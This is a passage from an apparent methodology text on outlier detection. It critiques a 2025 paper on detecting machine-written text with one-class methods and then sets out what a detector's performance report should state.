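Sometimes a developer has data from both classes and has to decide which one to treat as the inliers. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) detect machine-written text by treating text from language models as the inliers and human writing as the outliers. They argue that human writing varies too much for any sample to cover it, while text from a limited set of models is more uniform.

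The paper supports this with a theorem. If the human texts in a training set differ enough from human writing at large, some two-class classifier has a nearly perfect loss on the training distribution and a much higher loss in the real world. The theorem does not prove that training would produce such a classifier.

Their main detector uses DeepSVDD, which computes the average position of the machine-written training texts in a language encoder's feature space, then trains the encoder to pull those texts towards that fixed point. The detector classifies a new text as human if it lands far from that point. They also tested HRN, which trains a one-class classifier for each family of models, and an energy score from a classifier that learns which model wrote a text. The table gives each method's FPR95 in five tests.

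| Test | DeepSVDD | HRN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFake (27 models, 10 domains) | 8.9% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| DeepFake, unseen domains | 10.2% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepFake, unseen models | 25.8% | 30.9% | 38.1% |
| M4 (several languages) | 18.2% | 24.9% | 10.7% |
| RAID (includes deliberately altered text) | 38.3% | 57.5% | 28.3% |

Each detector ranks first on at least one test. On the standard DeepFake test, the ranking also depends on the measure. DeepSVDD has a higher AUROC than HRN (0.983 against 0.970), but its FPR95 is twice as high.

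Zeng and colleagues tested the choice of inliers by training DeepSVDD both ways on DeepFake. With machine text as the inliers, the AUROC was 0.938 and the FPR95 was 33.7%. With human text as the inliers, the AUROC was 0.696 and the FPR95 was 79.1%. This is good evidence that the machine text in DeepFake is easier to enclose than the human text, but it covers only one method and one data set. The argument also depends on machine text staying uniform, and FPR95 rose to between 26% and 38% on models absent from training. Text from a new model is statistically an outlier because it comes from a distribution absent from the training data, but the user wants the detector to accept it as machine-written.

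The check also shows how much the headline figure depends on outliers. Training on machine text alone gives 33.7%. Adding a second training objective that pushes human and machine texts apart lowers this to 8.9%, but that objective requires labelled human texts. The energy version also uses human texts in its main objective. These detectors are therefore closer to outlier exposure than to learning from inliers alone.

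The meaning of the 8.9% FPR95 is also uncertain, because Zeng and colleagues are inconsistent about which class is positive. In one place they call machine text the positive class, which makes FPR95 the share of human texts that the detector mistakes for machine text. Elsewhere they interpret a high FPR95 as machine text passing for human, which makes human text the positive class. The detector would mistake 89 of 1,000 human essays for machine text under the first reading and 50 under the second. Comparisons with older detectors also need caution, because the paper reports Binoculars' AUROC on DeepFake as 0.617 in its results table and 0.881 in its text.

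### What a performance report should state

A report should begin with the false-alarm rate, its interval and the number of calibration inliers behind it. With a threshold set on 1,000 inliers, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.4%. In benchmarks, the threshold is often set on the test inliers, which makes the rate exactly 5% on those images and hides this uncertainty. The report should also say whether deployment inliers could differ from the calibration set.

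The report should then list the families of outliers, giving the miss rate for each, the number of images tested and which error the figure measures. It should also name any outliers the developer used to choose settings or train the network, and disclose any known overlap between the outliers and the pretraining data. For ResNet-50 with the highest-probability score, the miss rates would be 77% on unfamiliar ImageNet classes, 70% on iNaturalist and 66% on textures.

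The summary figure should be the worst of these miss rates, 77%, because the average of 71% applies only when the three kinds of outlier are equally common. The miss rate could still be higher on outliers that weren't tested. For example, the binary classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with OpenImages photographs as outliers did well on three outlier sets but very badly on CIFAR-100.

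The report should also state the assumption that extends the result to untested outliers. If deployment outliers are a mixture of the tested families, the ResNet-50 miss rate lies between 66% and 77%. A weaker assumption allows new families but treats them as exchangeable with the tested ones, as if the same random process had picked them all. The ranking argument behind conformal p-values then applies to whole families, so the probability that the next family has a higher miss rate than all m tested families is at most 1/(m + 1), or 25% for three families and 11% for eight.

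Benchmark designers rarely pick outlier sets at random, so this assumption needs support. For the skin classifier, a developer could draw the test diseases at random from a registry of conditions outside the eight diagnoses. The 1/(m + 1) limit would then hold for another disease drawn at random from that registry, but not for images from outside it, such as photographs of carpets.
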